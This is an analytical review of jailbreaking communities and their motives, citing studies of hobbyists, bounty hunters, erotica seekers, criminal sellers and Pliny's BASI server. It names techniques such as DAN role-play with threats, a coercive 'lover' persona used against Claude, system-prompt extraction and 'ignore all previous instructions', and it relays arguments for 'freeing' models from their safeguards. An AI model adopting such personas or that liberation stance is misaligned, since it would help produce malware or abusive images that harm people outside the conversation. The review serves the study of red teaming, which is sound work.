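In *The intersection of artificial stupidity, creativity and ethics*, Keturakis (2026) treats jailbreaks as a form of creative writing. He uses "artificial stupidity" to mean pretending not to know what a thing is for in order to find a new use for it. His examples include Micheál O'Connell, a London artist who goes through a supermarket's automatic checkout without buying anything and leaves with a receipt. A jailbreak similarly makes a language model work outside the purpose its manufacturer defined.

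Keturakis argues that jailbreaks are both tools for getting past restrictions and stories that lead their users to reflect on themselves. He attributes their success to what language models learn from human writing. Heroes in that writing usually face opponents, so a model trained on it will readily supply one side of a conflict when a prompt contains the other. Rebellion for the sake of freedom is a particularly effective plot because people have written about it so often. He also sees a resemblance between jailbreaks and the narratives of conspiracy theories.

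He uses close reading, which means examining a few texts in detail and connecting them with the wider culture. He chose jailbreaks that vividly illustrated their narrative features, and took them from two collections in which users could rank the prompts. This method works well for describing a genre, but it provides weaker evidence about why people write, because he did not ask them. Some of Inie and colleagues' interviewees thought of themselves as artists or performers, but a person can write a good story simply because stories work on chatbots.

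*Blind Compliance* (Ackles and Whitson, 2026), a second close reading, reaches a much darker conclusion. It examines a popular jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude that gives the model a character who is in love with the user. Within the story, refusing a request amounts to betraying the relationship. Ackles and Whitson compare the prompt line by line with Evan Stark's account of coercive control, in which one partner dominates the other through behaviour such as threats, surveillance and isolation. They conclude that the jailbreak re-enacts this pattern, whether or not the model experiences anything. They also call it misleading to describe jailbreaking as liberating the model, as jailbreakers like to do, because the prompt gives the model a new prescribed identity rather than uncovering a true one.

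However, they make no claims about anybody's intentions. They report that the prompt's author, who calls himself Spiritual Spell, describes it as his answer to Claude's training. He says that prompts like DAN did not work on a model that could reason about whether its replies fitted its principles. So he seems to have treated jailbreaking Claude at least partly as a technical problem. *Power at the Prompt* (2025), a master's dissertation at the University of Warwick, instead studies jailbreaks as part of a negotiation over power. All of these readings could be right about the texts, but none shows whether the author was enjoying himself.

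### The people the interviews missed

Inie and colleagues recruited people who already published their jailbreaks and were happy to talk about them on camera. Such people are more likely than others to have motives they can admit to. The researchers reported that new interviews had stopped adding much, but this applies only to that visible group. Someone who privately used a jailbreak to write scam messages would have had no reason to post about it or recommend a friend for an interview.

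Inie and colleagues accept that people can jailbreak models with malicious intent, but they count only the non-malicious, openly shared kind as red teaming. This is a reasonable way to define a subject, but it rules out any malicious jailbreaker as a counterexample, so the absence of malice in the study is partly a result of the definition. Readers who apply the study to jailbreakers in general will think them more benign than they are.

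People who act out of curiosity can still cause harm. The paper mentions Robert Tappan Morris, who wrote a program "simply to see if it could be done" and brought down the early internet with it in 1988.

The researchers call their findings a snapshot of late 2022 and early 2023, and many of the techniques they recorded have stopped working. Inie told Dolan that the general theory had nevertheless held up well. She was talking about the strategies people use, and her claim is plausible because later researchers who classified jailbreaks arrived at similar categories. But there seems to be no comparable interview study of the large dedicated forums and Discord servers, so nobody has really checked whether the people who joined in 2024 or 2025 had the same motives as the first few dozen.

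The nearest thing to a successor, *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026), is about professionals. It draws on interviews with 22 practitioners who create or reuse collections of prompts for testing models. Their reasons ranged from observing the jailbreaks people were using in the wild to filling technical or regulatory gaps. Depending on their academic background, some saw the work as exploration, which is close to what the early hobbyists described, while others saw it as classifying harms. A hobbyist in December 2022 would hardly have worried about regulation, but European law now provides for red teaming, and companies employ people to do it.

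Hobbyists can now also earn money from jailbreaking. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a new set of safeguards, most of them through a bug bounty programme, which offers rewards for reports of security flaws. Applicants had to say whether they were new to jailbreaking, did it part-time or as a hobby, or hunted bug bounties full-time. Most of those invited had done it before, and a fair number were full-time bounty hunters. Curiosity alone no longer explains why these full-time hunters spend their working days on it, though some may have started for fun and may still enjoy it. An interviewer today would probably hear much more about pay from them than Inie and colleagues heard in their interviews.

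The other big gap in this explanation is people who want the forbidden answer itself. The jailbreak writers in the interview study seldom seem to have had any use for the crimes and recipes they asked for, which were interchangeable targets in a game. Spiritual Spell's announcement of his Claude jailbreak displayed malware, pornography, and instructions for making drugs and weapons, perhaps only to prove that the prompt worked. But someone who copies the prompt may actually want one of those things. In the British survey by Grosse and Ebert, getting specific information was about as common a motive as having fun.

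## Who wants the content that the models refuse to give?

People who want the forbidden content would welcome a chatbot that never refused anything, though it would spoil the game for people who jailbreak for fun. A jailbreak is only one way to get that content. One user quoted in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) got frustrated with the filter on Character.AI, a service where people design fictional characters and talk to them, and so "looked for chatbots with no filters".

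The two groups overlap. Many of the jailbreakers in the British survey by Grosse and Ebert gave more than one motive, and readers often can't tell from a post which one mattered. *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) presents 609 test prompts built from conversations with a social chatbot that users had posted on a Korean forum similar to Reddit. The users were testing the chatbot or playing games with it, but the researchers also note that people tend to start sexual conversations with such humanlike bots or try to tame them. Someone who posts such a conversation may have wanted the conversation itself, approval from the forum, or both.

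What people seek ranges from love scenes to malware, and the evidence is much better for some kinds of content than for others.

### Adult fiction and role-play

Sexual content has the clearest following. A subreddit called ChatGPT NSFW, where people share ways of getting the chatbot to talk dirty, had more than 50,000 users when The New York Times profiled Ayrin in 2025. r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which covered all kinds of forbidden content, was roughly three times as large in May of that year. Some of its members surely wanted sexual content too, though nobody seems to have counted them.

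People also look for explicit material on sites that weren't designed for it, such as FlowGPT, where users share prompts and chatbots. Li et al. (2026) found that chatbots labelled "NSFW" had a significant presence there. 404 Media described another community whose members make sexual characters, share thousands of them for free and run them on their own computers.

*Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what such users want. The researchers collected descriptions of 5.76 million Character.AI bots and analysed 2,468 of them closely. Among the most popular bots, 63 per cent were written to have an intimate relationship with the user, defined broadly enough to include a secret crush. About a quarter involved unequal power, such as between a boss and an assistant, and 22 per cent had some connection with violence. Much of this resembles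 popular romantic fiction. The researchers also read 2,078 Reddit posts, mostly from forums about Character.AI, and found that users complained far more often about too little sexual behaviour than about too much.

Sex may not be the main attraction of AI companions, however. *Me and My Bot* (2026) found that sex and erotic role-play were the main subject of fewer than 8 per cent of the posts about relationships in companion communities on Reddit. Companionship and romance were each the main subject of about six times as many. Interest in sex could be higher than these figures suggest, because some subreddits prohibit explicit material and people may prefer not to discuss sex with strangers. Some users want less of it. In *Technically Love* (2026), which covers Reddit posts about romance with AI, many people reported unsolicited sexual advances from their bots.

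### From a refusal to a forum

Ayrin was already having sexual conversations with Leo, her ChatGPT boyfriend, when orange warning messages began to appear in the chat. According to NDTV, she worried that OpenAI might block her account, so she turned to the forum ChatGPT NSFW. Members there posted tips, sample prompts and transcripts of their own flirtatious chats. She seems to have gone there so that she could continue her conversations with Leo.

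Many Character.AI users had a similar experience. The company tightened its filters over several years, presumably because so many of its users were minors. One user complained that the filter now stopped even cuddling and kissing. It could also cut off a reply halfway through, often just as a scene reached its climax. Many users believed the filter had made the characters duller and more forgetful. Some asked on Reddit how to get around it. Others answered with techniques they had tested or showed off their results, and people who admired a result asked how it was done.

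These users did not need to find a jailbreak forum, because they asked for help where they already discussed their characters. This makes it hard to say how many people share jailbreaks, since such posts may appear only occasionally on a fan forum. Kieserman and colleagues did not count them. They also reworded quotations to protect people's privacy. They collected the Reddit data in mid-2025, but the data available to them ended seven months earlier, so they missed any reaction to later changes.

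Instead of jailbreaking a model, users can switch to another service, and Kieserman and colleagues warn that heavy restrictions may push them towards less regulated platforms. Complaining also works sometimes. *Me and My Bot* recounts how Replika, an AI companion app, removed its erotic role-play and then reversed the decision after many users experienced the change as a real loss.

Adults who want erotica from ChatGPT still have a reason to look for a jailbreak. OpenAI had planned a sexually explicit chatbot, but *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reports that it put the plan on hold indefinitely in March 2026, amid growing concern about the risks to society and to the company's reputation. There was still no launch date in September, when Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that requests for erotica remained subject to the existing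 restrictions.

### Mistaken refusals and frank information

A writer whose chatbot won't take a love scene past a kiss may reasonably think that the filter has made a mistake. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, the author with the gory scene and the person whose request the chatbot had misread seem to have had this complaint. Others with the same complaint could have ticked "specific information" instead, so these two cases don't show how common it is.

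That box also includes anyone who wanted frank medical, legal or drug information, and no study seems to have counted these people separately. They probably exist, because looking things up was the main reason participants used chatbots in their free time, and 159 of the 906 had noticed a chatbot deliberately withholding information they wanted. Forum posts are unlikely to show how many there are, because a general-purpose jailbreak doesn't show what people will use it to ask, and people with an embarrassing health problem have good reason not to post about it.

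### Sexual images of real people

Some jailbreakers want to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Emanuel Maiberg of 404 Media has spent a couple of years following a Telegram group whose members look for ways around image generators' safeguards. Pixel Envy's *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok* quotes him as saying that the people in such images include minors. The group's members plainly want the images themselves, and they use them mostly to harass and bully women.

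Nobody knows how many people use jailbreaks to make nonconsensual sexualised images, but most people who make them probably don't need to. At the end of 2025, users of X were getting them from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Copyleaks, a detection company, conservatively estimated that about one such image a minute was appearing in the stream it observed on 31 December, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. Telegram users exchanged tips, but Grok also accepted openly abusive requests. Indicator separately reported that Clothoff, one of the best-known websites built to make these images, received 1.98 million visits in October 2025, more than twice its monthly average earlier that year. One person may account for several visits, but somebody with a single photograph and no technical skill could get an image there without joining a forum.

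### Crime, and where open forums lead

People also trade jailbreaks on criminal forums. *Flash Report*, from the security company ZeroFox, describes continuing discussion of them on the dark web, the part of the internet that requires special software to reach. In June 2026, people there began discussing jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 almost as soon as Anthropic released the models, and a Telegram channel was offering jailbreaks for older Claude models. ZeroFox calls these jailbreaks "alleged", which is sensible because a seller on a crime forum may have nothing that works.

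Criminals can also pay for an uncensored AI service instead of jailbreaking a model themselves. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) describes Luciferus, a subscription service whose sellers offered it as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT and Claude. The security company Sophos found that it could generate malware. Kriminal.ai advertises a chatbot with "no filters, no guardrails" directly to cybercriminals, on an ordinary website with five price levels. *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd) reports that researchers at ThreatDown found the service was reselling jailbroken access to Grok, so its customers may depend on a jailbreak without ever seeing it.

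Political extremists have also taken an interest in jailbreaking. *Say it's only fictional* (Molas and Lopes, 2024), written for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, examines far-right users who jailbreak AI. But plenty of misuse requires no jailbreak. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a content farm linked to Russia that used ChatGPT to translate posts and write batches of short comments, which are tasks that models do for ordinary customers every day.

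Ryan Aliapoulios, a researcher at the threat-intelligence service Open Measures, has tried to map how the open and criminal scenes connect. In IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, he said that jailbreaking had grown from a niche interest into an ecosystem in which people discover techniques on the anonymous message board 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell the results on Telegram. People use X for promotion and as a "gateway", because posts there often link to Discord or other places where people are working on new techniques.

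This account of what each platform is for is plausible, but it is weaker evidence that people move from one to the next. Aliapoulios called his view of X more a subjective interpretation than a finding from data. A link from X to a Discord server also doesn't lead to Telegram, where the selling happens, and most people who follow it may never go further. IT Brew treats jailbreakers and data thieves as much the same, but its example of a Telegram seller is a man offering data stolen from a company, with no sign that he had used a jailbreak.

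According to IT Brew, simply breaking an AI provider's policies can be legal even when it makes other misconduct possible, which is one reason people who mean harm are hard to track. Ayrin feared losing her account, not being arrested. The law is more likely to apply to what somebody makes with a jailbreak, such as a sexual image of a child, or to what they do with it afterwards. An investigator watching a Discord server may therefore see hundreds of people breaking a company's rules and be unable to tell which of them plan to commit a crime.

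### Harmless demand or a lower barrier?

Jailbreak forums may mostly serve adults who want erotica or fiction with fewer restrictions. The size of ChatGPT NSFW and the complaints from Character.AI users support this reading. OpenAI's plan for an explicit chatbot suggests that the company did not consider erotica for adults harmful in itself. However, some of the people trying to get past Character.AI's filters were probably children. The service allowed users from the age of 13 until it announced in October 2025 that it would ban under-18s, and many of the Reddit posts about excessive use mention classes or homework. Sexual content is also harmful when it shows a real person who never agreed to it.

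Alternatively, the forums may make things easier for people who mean harm, even if nearly every member is harmless. If a jailbreak is universal, a prompt that someone wrote for a love scene might also produce malware for a stranger who copies it. A small share of malicious readers could therefore matter more than thousands of romance writers.

How much a shared prompt helps depends on the content. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported that the UK AI Security Institute could jailbreak every leading model it tested. Getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. A skilled attacker who needs only ten minutes gains little from a forum, but a beginner might gain a lot. For the most dangerous material, a working prompt would save even an expert several hours, but a jailbreak that works for erotica may well fail against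 the stronger safeguards on that material. Davies also found that models people can download and run on their own computers were 15 times easier to compromise, which also helps some people do without a forum.

AI companies hold much of the missing evidence. They could check what people ask for after pasting in a prompt that has appeared on a public forum. The forums would look fairly harmless if almost all of these people asked for fiction, but not if a noticeable number asked for malware. Creo and colleagues measured complexity and toxicity, which reveal little about what people wanted.

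Researchers could also compare the prompts sold by services like Kriminal.ai with dated forum posts to learn where the sellers get their jailbreaks. If the sellers copy from open forums, hobbyists are supplying criminals who may never have joined. But closing a forum such as r/ChatGPTJailbreak would hardly affect sellers who write their own. An experiment could measure how much forums help beginners by giving two groups the same forbidden but safely chosen task and letting only one group use a forum. Participants in the study by Yu and others could often jailbreak models without special training, so the difference might be smaller than the forums' critics expect.

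The demand for erotica would be easiest to test if OpenAI released an adult version of ChatGPT. Members who only wanted erotica would have little reason to stay on the forums, so the number who left would roughly show how many had come for it.

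## What do members mean by censorship and by freeing the AI?

Jailbreakers who complain about censorship can mean any of four things. Some think adults should be free to read whatever they like. Some object that the models have a political slant. Others don't trust companies to decide what an AI may say. A few believe that the model itself is confined and should be freed.

People often treat these claims as one, partly because the word "censorship" doesn't specify who is being silenced. Downes (2025), in *elder-plinius*, asked whether safeguards censor the people who use an AI as well as the AI. But a person can accept some of the four claims and reject others. For example, someone can want frank answers from a chatbot they regard as just a program, and someone who thinks models have feelings might want stricter rules about how people treat them.

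### What adults may read

One person Inie and colleagues interviewed said that if a chatbot says something rude in a private conversation and "you're the only person who sees it, who cares, right?" Another didn't think it mattered whether an AI said racist things, because people would be racist or not regardless.

This argument is strongest for text that somebody has deliberately sought out. Inie and colleagues point out that a user who spends twenty turns goading a model into a toxic reply is unlikely to be shocked by it. Adults can also buy violent novels and read about drugs in a library, so a chatbot that refuses the same material is stricter than bookshops and libraries. In TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 849 transcript* (2025), the journalism professor Jeff Jarvis compares safeguards to a demand in 1470s Italy that the Pope censor books before they left the press. He says the press was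 a general machine, and nobody could anticipate everything people would do with it.

However, a chatbot can write a new scam message or malware on request, whereas a press only copies what someone has already written. That material harms people other than the user who requested it. Even the interviewee who asked "who cares" thought it was wrong to trick a chatbot on social media into insulting other people.

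Private output can also hurt the reader. Another interviewee described some ordinary problems to a counselling chatbot he was testing, and it suggested that he kill himself. He had not chosen to read that, so an argument about free choice doesn't apply. The argument does support fewer restrictions on fiction, offensive language and general information.

### A political slant

The creator of DAN 6.0 told Vice that he disliked the "sociopolitical biases" built into ChatGPT, and that DAN made it easier to draw attention to them. Right-wing influencers also saw a bias and were calling ChatGPT "woke", and some conservatives were inventing scenarios in which it could prevent a nuclear apocalypse only by using a racial slur.

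Vice answered that these supposed biases came from moderation that kept the model from promoting hatred and conspiracy theories. Removing the moderation would not make the model neutral, because its training text is also biased. ChatGPT's answer to whether a person should be tortured had been yes if the person came from North Korea, Syria or Iran.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the safeguards hide an impartial chatbot, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint, because a company can apply reasonable rules unevenly. *Power at the Prompt*, the Warwick dissertation on jailbreaks and power, cites studies that measured political leanings in language models' answers, although the direction and size of the leaning varied with the test and the model version.

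DAN was a poor way to investigate this. The prompt told ChatGPT to play a rule-breaker, so DAN's statement that a dictatorship should replace democracy may only have been what such a character would say. A fairer test would be to ask the ordinary chatbot matched questions about left-wing and right-wing politicians and compare the answers.

More usefully, jailbreakers also get chatbots to disclose their system prompts, the instructions a company gives a model before the user types anything. Pliny the Liberator, the founder of the Discord server BASI, publishes these prompts in a collection called Claritas. When a panellist on TWiT asked how anyone could find out who was making Grok flatter Elon Musk, Pliny recommended this method. He thinks the text is probably genuine if the chatbot produces the same version several times. A system prompt would reveal an instruction to praise Musk, but not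 a slant the model had acquired in training.

### Pliny the Liberator

Pliny is the best-known advocate of the other two claims, that companies shouldn't decide what an AI may say and that the AI should be free. He is anonymous and uses a voice changer in interviews. He named himself after Pliny the Elder, the Roman naturalist who died after sailing towards Mount Vesuvius during an eruption, and told VentureBeat (2024) that he admired his namesake's curiosity and bravery. He was known then as Pliny the Prompter, but by the end of 2025 he was appearing on podcasts as Pliny the Liberator.

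Pliny says he had no real technical background when he took up prompting around early 2023, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4. TWiT's host, Leo Laporte, wondered afterwards whether this was true, because Pliny talked so much like a hacker. Pliny gave an old hacker slogan, "Information wants to be free", as the principle for his work.

When VentureBeat asked why he liked jailbreaking, he wrote, "I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something." He said finding a jailbreak felt like "liberating the AI" and like a personal victory over researchers with far greater resources. He also wanted people to know what AI could really do, and companies to realise that their safeguards were mostly futile. He thought jailbreaks unlocked useful things such as humour, songs, and medical or financial analysis.

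Eighteen months later, in Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), an interviewer asked him whether liberation was essential to his work or just a party trick. He called it "central" and said it was what motivated him. His commitment to liberation may have grown out of the game, or he may have been answering a different question. His early answer is much like what the hobbyists of 2022 said about challenge and fun, so ideology alone doesn't explain his motives.

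According to VentureBeat, Pliny launched the BASI server in May 2023. He told the publication that he had started jailbreaking about nine months before the interview, which would be three months after he founded the server. The May date fits better with his later account of starting to jailbreak around the release of GPT-4.

The BASI server began as Pliny and a few friends from Twitter, who set each other red-teaming games and competed to extract the hidden instructions of customised chatbots. Pliny said its purpose was to teach people about prompting and jailbreaking, to advance research, and ultimately to "cultivate the wisest group of AI incantors to manifest Benevolent ASI". BASI is apparently short for "Benevolent ASI", where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.

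Estimates of the group's size vary widely. John V, a colleague of Pliny's who helps lead it, told Latent Space in December 2025 that it had about 40,000 members. Laporte said the same month that it had more than 100,000, and a figure of 20,000 was reported elsewhere in 2026. None of these figures measures how many members share Pliny's beliefs. John V said that several AI security start-ups copied material from the server to build their own safeguards, which is nearly the opposite of what Pliny wants.

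### Who should decide what an AI may say?

David McCarthy, who runs another of the Discord servers, does not trust companies to decide what an AI may say. Pliny agrees. He told TWiT that developers see themselves as "the arbiters" of what is acceptable and even of morality. He said that more than a billion people now use chatbots, and that many consult them when making decisions. He calls these systems an "exocortex", an extra layer of the brain outside the body, and thinks the public deserves an "ingredient list" for it.

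This is a serious argument even if the developers mean well. A few companies can influence what a billion people learn, through rules those people mostly cannot see. Pliny thinks commercial pressure makes the companies care too much about publicity and short-term test scores. The companies also make mistakes. Pliny described a chemistry professor who ran a non-profit for AI research agents and had to stop using Claude because its filter kept blocking his harmless requests. Pliny says he jailbroke the model to get the professor the information he needed.

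He would rather prevent harm outside the model. Governments restrict sales of pseudoephedrine because people can make methamphetamine from it, and he expects similar measures to work for the dangers that worry AI companies. But controls on materials would not stop people from creating malware, which requires no physical ingredients, or from harassing someone with sexual images.

Pliny also argues that safeguards on commercial models achieve little, because a determined criminal will switch to an open model, which anyone can download, and remove its safeguards. But if open models are good enough for the criminal, they are presumably good enough for an adult who wants no restrictions, who then has little need to jailbreak ChatGPT. Pliny acknowledged that it might be "a different story" if the big companies were far ahead of open models. The case for safeguards is therefore strongest for tasks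 that the leading models do much better than open ones, which are also the tasks where jailbreaks are most useful.

Somebody has to decide what a model will do, and if the company doesn't, the government may. In June 2026, the US restricted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and for a while ordinary users had less access than they would have had under Anthropic's own rules. Techdirt (2026) reported that Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had provided the tip-off about the jailbreak. It also noted that some venture capitalists who had accused the Biden administration of wanting to shut down powerful models were now cheering the Trump administration for doing it.

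Pliny also accepts some limits. He told TWiT that information should probably be free "in most cases", with perhaps a few exceptions, and that a chatbot that encourages suicide is "different territory". His disagreement with the companies is partly about where the limits should be. The complaint about secrecy is harder to rebut, but the companies could address much of it without giving up their safeguards. They could, for example, publish their system prompts and give people like the chemistry professor a quick way to appeal.

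### Is there anyone to free?

Pliny told VentureBeat that removing the models' "chains" would make a future conflict between humans and sentient AI less likely. This argument doesn't require certainty that today's models feel anything. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), by Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung, cites some philosophers who think that current or near-future AI systems have welfare, meaning that things can go well or badly for them, and others who are sceptical. If there is a real chance that models have welfare, it may be wrong to train them to suppress what they would otherwise say. It may also be unwise to begin relations with a powerful new kind of mind by confining it.

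A jailbreak leaves the model itself unchanged, so it doesn't free anything. Ackles and Whitson object that it only prescribes another identity for the model.

The methods can also be cruel, at least within the prompt's story. *Power at the Prompt* describes a later version of DAN in which the user has freed the character, and the character must never let anyone return it to prison. DAN 5.0's creator advised Reddit users that they could "scare" the chatbot with his points system. There is nobody to liberate if the model feels nothing, and if it does feel something, threatening it with death seems worse than training it to decline requests.

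Some jailbreaks don't rely on threats. Pliny says he works mostly by intuition, forming "a bond" with the model and exploring with it. But he told Latent Space that the exploring continues "until you get the output that you're looking for", so the user still decides where it ends. A jailbreaker who wanted to respect the model's wishes would sometimes have to accept a refusal.

Some of Pliny's language suggests that he thinks AI is somebody. He has called a model an "alien intelligence", and he told TWiT that his message to the companies is "set him free". He immediately added that this was partly because AI is our exocortex. He told Latent Space that liberation was "not just about the models, it's about our minds too". He expects people and AI to become so closely joined that restrictions on one will limit the other, so in that sense freeing the AI is largely a way of freeing its users.

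At other times he seems to mean something more ordinary. He complains that the companies are steering models towards office work when they could be exploring "the fun stuff", and says that safeguards "lobotomize" a model, by which he mainly means that they make it less capable and creative. His evidence is thin. He told Latent Space that developers who care less about safeguards seem to get better test scores for the size of their models, but gave no figures.

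He has not settled on a single meaning, and perhaps doesn't feel the need to. He described the model to TWiT as an alien intelligence and, almost immediately afterward, as "kind of a mirror". Most plausibly, he hopes for literal freedom for some future AI and uses the word more loosely for today's chatbots. He appears to take the idea seriously, since he says that he and his colleagues avoid paid work that would "lobotomize" a model or alter its personality, and prefer to look for weaknesses in the systems around it.

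His followers' beliefs are even harder to know. John V compared Pliny to King Arthur and their circle to the knights of the Round Table, but he described their work as a security tester would, as protecting models from bad actors and the public from rogue models. No study seems to have asked BASI's members whether they think a chatbot is a captive. Their use of Pliny's slogans would not reveal much either, because he puts his name and catchphrases into his prompts, and anyone who copies a prompt because it works copies those too.

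### Fortresses, demons and captives

Jailbreakers in the winter of 2022–23 pictured the model in several ways, only one of which was as a prisoner. Inie and colleagues collected their interviewees' figures of speech and sorted them by what each compared the model to. The table gives some examples.

| The model as | What interviewees said |
|---|---|
| A fortress | "Getting around the walls", "bypassing the guard" |
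| An object | "Pushing it into a corner", getting it to "fall over" |
| A vehicle | Steering, hijacking or derailing it |
| A material | Trying to bend or break it |
| A cake | Morality was "baked into this thing" |
| A deity | "Invoking GPT-3", and borrowing patterns from religious services |
| A captive or servant | Forcing it, subjugating it, getting it to "break out" |

The model was most often compared to a fortress, and next most often to an object. Neither comparison implies that the model wants anything. In the first, the user is outside the walls and wants something kept inside, and in the second the user is just pushing the object. Both suit people who were mainly looking for the model's limits, and security specialists also tend to picture the systems they test as fortresses.

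Even under the heading "captive or servant", only one of the three phrases the researchers listed is about escape. The other two are about making the model obey. The interviewee who talked about subjugating AIs asked the researchers later in the conversation not to put his name to the remark, so they removed his participant number. He evidently worried about how it would sound, but this doesn't show that he thought he had wronged anybody.

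The numbers are small, and the researchers chose the headings themselves. A figure of speech may also reveal very little about what someone believes, since people who talk of "killing" a computer program do not think it was alive. Still, if freeing the AI had been a common aim among the first jailbreakers, more of them would probably have talked about freeing it.

The comparison to a deity is part of the same vocabulary as the talk of demons and spells. The interviewee who liked to call prompts spells said the habit started in Twitter group chats, as a joke that machine learning was closer to alchemy than to science. He thought a jailbreaker had more of a "pile of powders and potions" than a toolbox. Pliny uses similar language when he calls BASI's members "incantors", but he uses it to describe a mission, which can make it sound closer to a faith than to a joke about ignorance.

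### When manipulating a model hurts

Valen Tagliabue, a jailbreaker who takes the possibility of AI welfare seriously, has come to feel very differently about the work. He found manipulating a model painful and sought help afterwards.

He and Dung study what models prefer by testing both what they say and what they do. Psychologists use both kinds of test with people, while scientists who study animal welfare have to rely on behaviour, for example by observing how an animal balances competing needs. The approach assumes that satisfying an AI's preferences is connected with its welfare, which sceptics may well dispute. But it at least treats what the model wants as an open question, whereas Pliny's talk of chains assumes the answer.

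Tagliabue found the manipulation itself hard to bear, but this distress is not evidence that the model suffered. Acting cruelly in a convincing conversation can upset a person whether or not the model feels anything. Pliny told TWiT about a disconcerting experience of his own, in which a voice model he was testing "turned on" him and repeated that it was trapped and wanted him to feel its pain. He gave this as an example of "AI psychosis", a popular term for losing touch with reality through conversations with a chatbot. He seems to have concluded that people need to explore the models further and learn more about them.

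Researchers have begun to treat such reactions as an occupational hazard. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that red teaming can damage mental health in ways particular to the job, because testers have to play malicious people and talk a model into producing harmful material. Red teamers are usually compared to content moderators, who remove disturbing posts from social media. But moderators mostly look at what other people have made, while red teamers also have to imagine the abuse. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) calls this an "antagonistic imagination" and gives the example of a tester who has to study hateful groups in order to imitate them.

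That paper also acknowledges that there was little empirical research on the psychological effects of red teaming, so much of the concern is based on its resemblance to other distressing jobs. Both papers are about red teamers in general, and neither shows how many hobbyists suffer this way. A hobbyist can stop whenever the work becomes unpleasant, but has no employer to arrange breaks or counselling.

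### Jailbreaking as resistance

*Power at the Prompt* makes an academic version of the case against the companies. It draws on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who argued that modern institutions such as schools and barracks control people by watching them, judging them against a norm and keeping records on them. The dissertation finds the same three techniques in chatbots. Companies log conversations, train models to give approved answers, and reward users with better replies when they phrase requests in the expected way.

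Foucault used the term "counter-conduct" for resistance that arises inside such a system and turns its own tools against it. People who practise it want to be governed differently rather than to overthrow anything. DAN fits this description well, because it instructs an obedient chatbot to disobey. The user also copies the companies' methods by watching the character and punishing it for wrong answers. One version compares OpenAI to an annoying mosquito. The dissertation concludes that ever-tighter filters will keep provoking new jailbreaks, and recommends more openness and rules that companies write with users.

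This reading is based on about 500 prompts and policy documents, which the author chose from two public prompt collections and from official texts, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The author did not interview anyone. The author labelled each text by its purpose and by which of Foucault's ideas it illustrated. Because the author classed jailbreaks as counter-conduct from the start, the study could not have shown otherwise.

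Two of the dissertation's three main examples are also weaker than DAN. One is a near-gibberish string that defeats safeguards for statistical reasons. Researchers generated it with an algorithm, so it is hard to see as a protest by users. The other concerns the European Union's AI Act. The dissertation says that after OpenAI began citing the Act in 2024, jailbreakers started quoting legal language in their prompts as if it gave them permission. This would be good evidence that they were answering the authorities in the authorities' own terms, but the collection it cites for these prompts is dated 2023.

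*Ignore All Previous Instructions* describes a different kind of resistance, against people who run propaganda bots on social media. A user who suspects that an account is automated replies by telling it to ignore its previous instructions and do some harmless task. If the account complies, other readers can see that it is a bot, and nobody has had to delete a post. The paper presents this as a form of peace building. It illustrates the tactic with a widely shared screenshot of a supposed Russian bot, but notes that the screenshot is unverified.

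Neither paper can show that jailbreakers in general see themselves as resisting anyone. *Power at the Prompt* notes that some jailbreakers present their exploits as moral crusades and others as playful vandalism. Readers can also seldom tell from a prompt in a public collection whether its author believed the story in it.

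## Where do new jailbreaks appear, and how do they spread?

In 2023, the year researchers have studied most closely, new jailbreaks tended to appear first on Reddit or Discord and to reach prompt-sharing websites about three weeks later. Most never spread beyond the couple of people who posted them. A few spread for months as dozens of people reworded them. Researchers know much less about how jailbreaks spread today.

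### What each kind of place is for

Small group chats suit half-formed ideas, like the odd ones that some of Inie and colleagues' interviewees shared on Twitter. Professional red teamers had an invitation-only Slack group that they could join regardless of employer. A failed attempt matters little in such groups because only a few acquaintances see it.

A Discord server lets a larger group work in much the same way. Members can try a prompt while its author is still online and keep finished prompts in a separate channel. *PrompTrend* found that about half the jailbreaks it collected from Discord relied mainly on psychological pressure, such as emotional appeals. Two-thirds of those from GitHub, where programmers store and publish code, relied on technical tricks such as encoding the request.

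Subreddits are better for showing off a jailbreak or asking for one. Posts stay where strangers can find them, and the comments often discuss whether the prompt still works.

Websites and code repositories give jailbreakers a place to store jailbreaks, which the first jailbreakers badly lacked. Inie and colleagues found that most of what people knew was scattered around the internet in screenshots, from which text can't be copied directly. Most interviewees also had no system for keeping their own prompts. One described his notes as "a jumbled mess", and another had left his in a phone app and in GitHub discussions. Many thought they should be more organised, and the few enthusiasts who collected examples were filling this gap.

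These roles overlap, and a jailbreak need not pass through the places in any fixed order. *PrompTrend* names Reddit as the place of initial discovery in one passage and Discord in another. Its diagram shows a jailbreak moving from forums to GitHub, then to Discord and Twitter, and finally to Reddit, but this example is hypothetical. The study took a single snapshot of 198 prompts from the first five months of 2025, so it could not measure how jailbreaks moved. It probably also understates Reddit's share, because the three subreddits it monitored did not include r/ChatGPTJailbreak.

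### Jailbreak Chat

Alex Albert was a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington when he came across the jailbreaking subreddits. Soon he was writing new jailbreaks almost every day. In *Why "Jailbreaking" ChatGPT is a public service*, a spring 2023 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he called the sharing on Reddit "such a disorganized process". Good prompts were mixed in with random ones, and anyone who wanted to build on an old post had to search for it.

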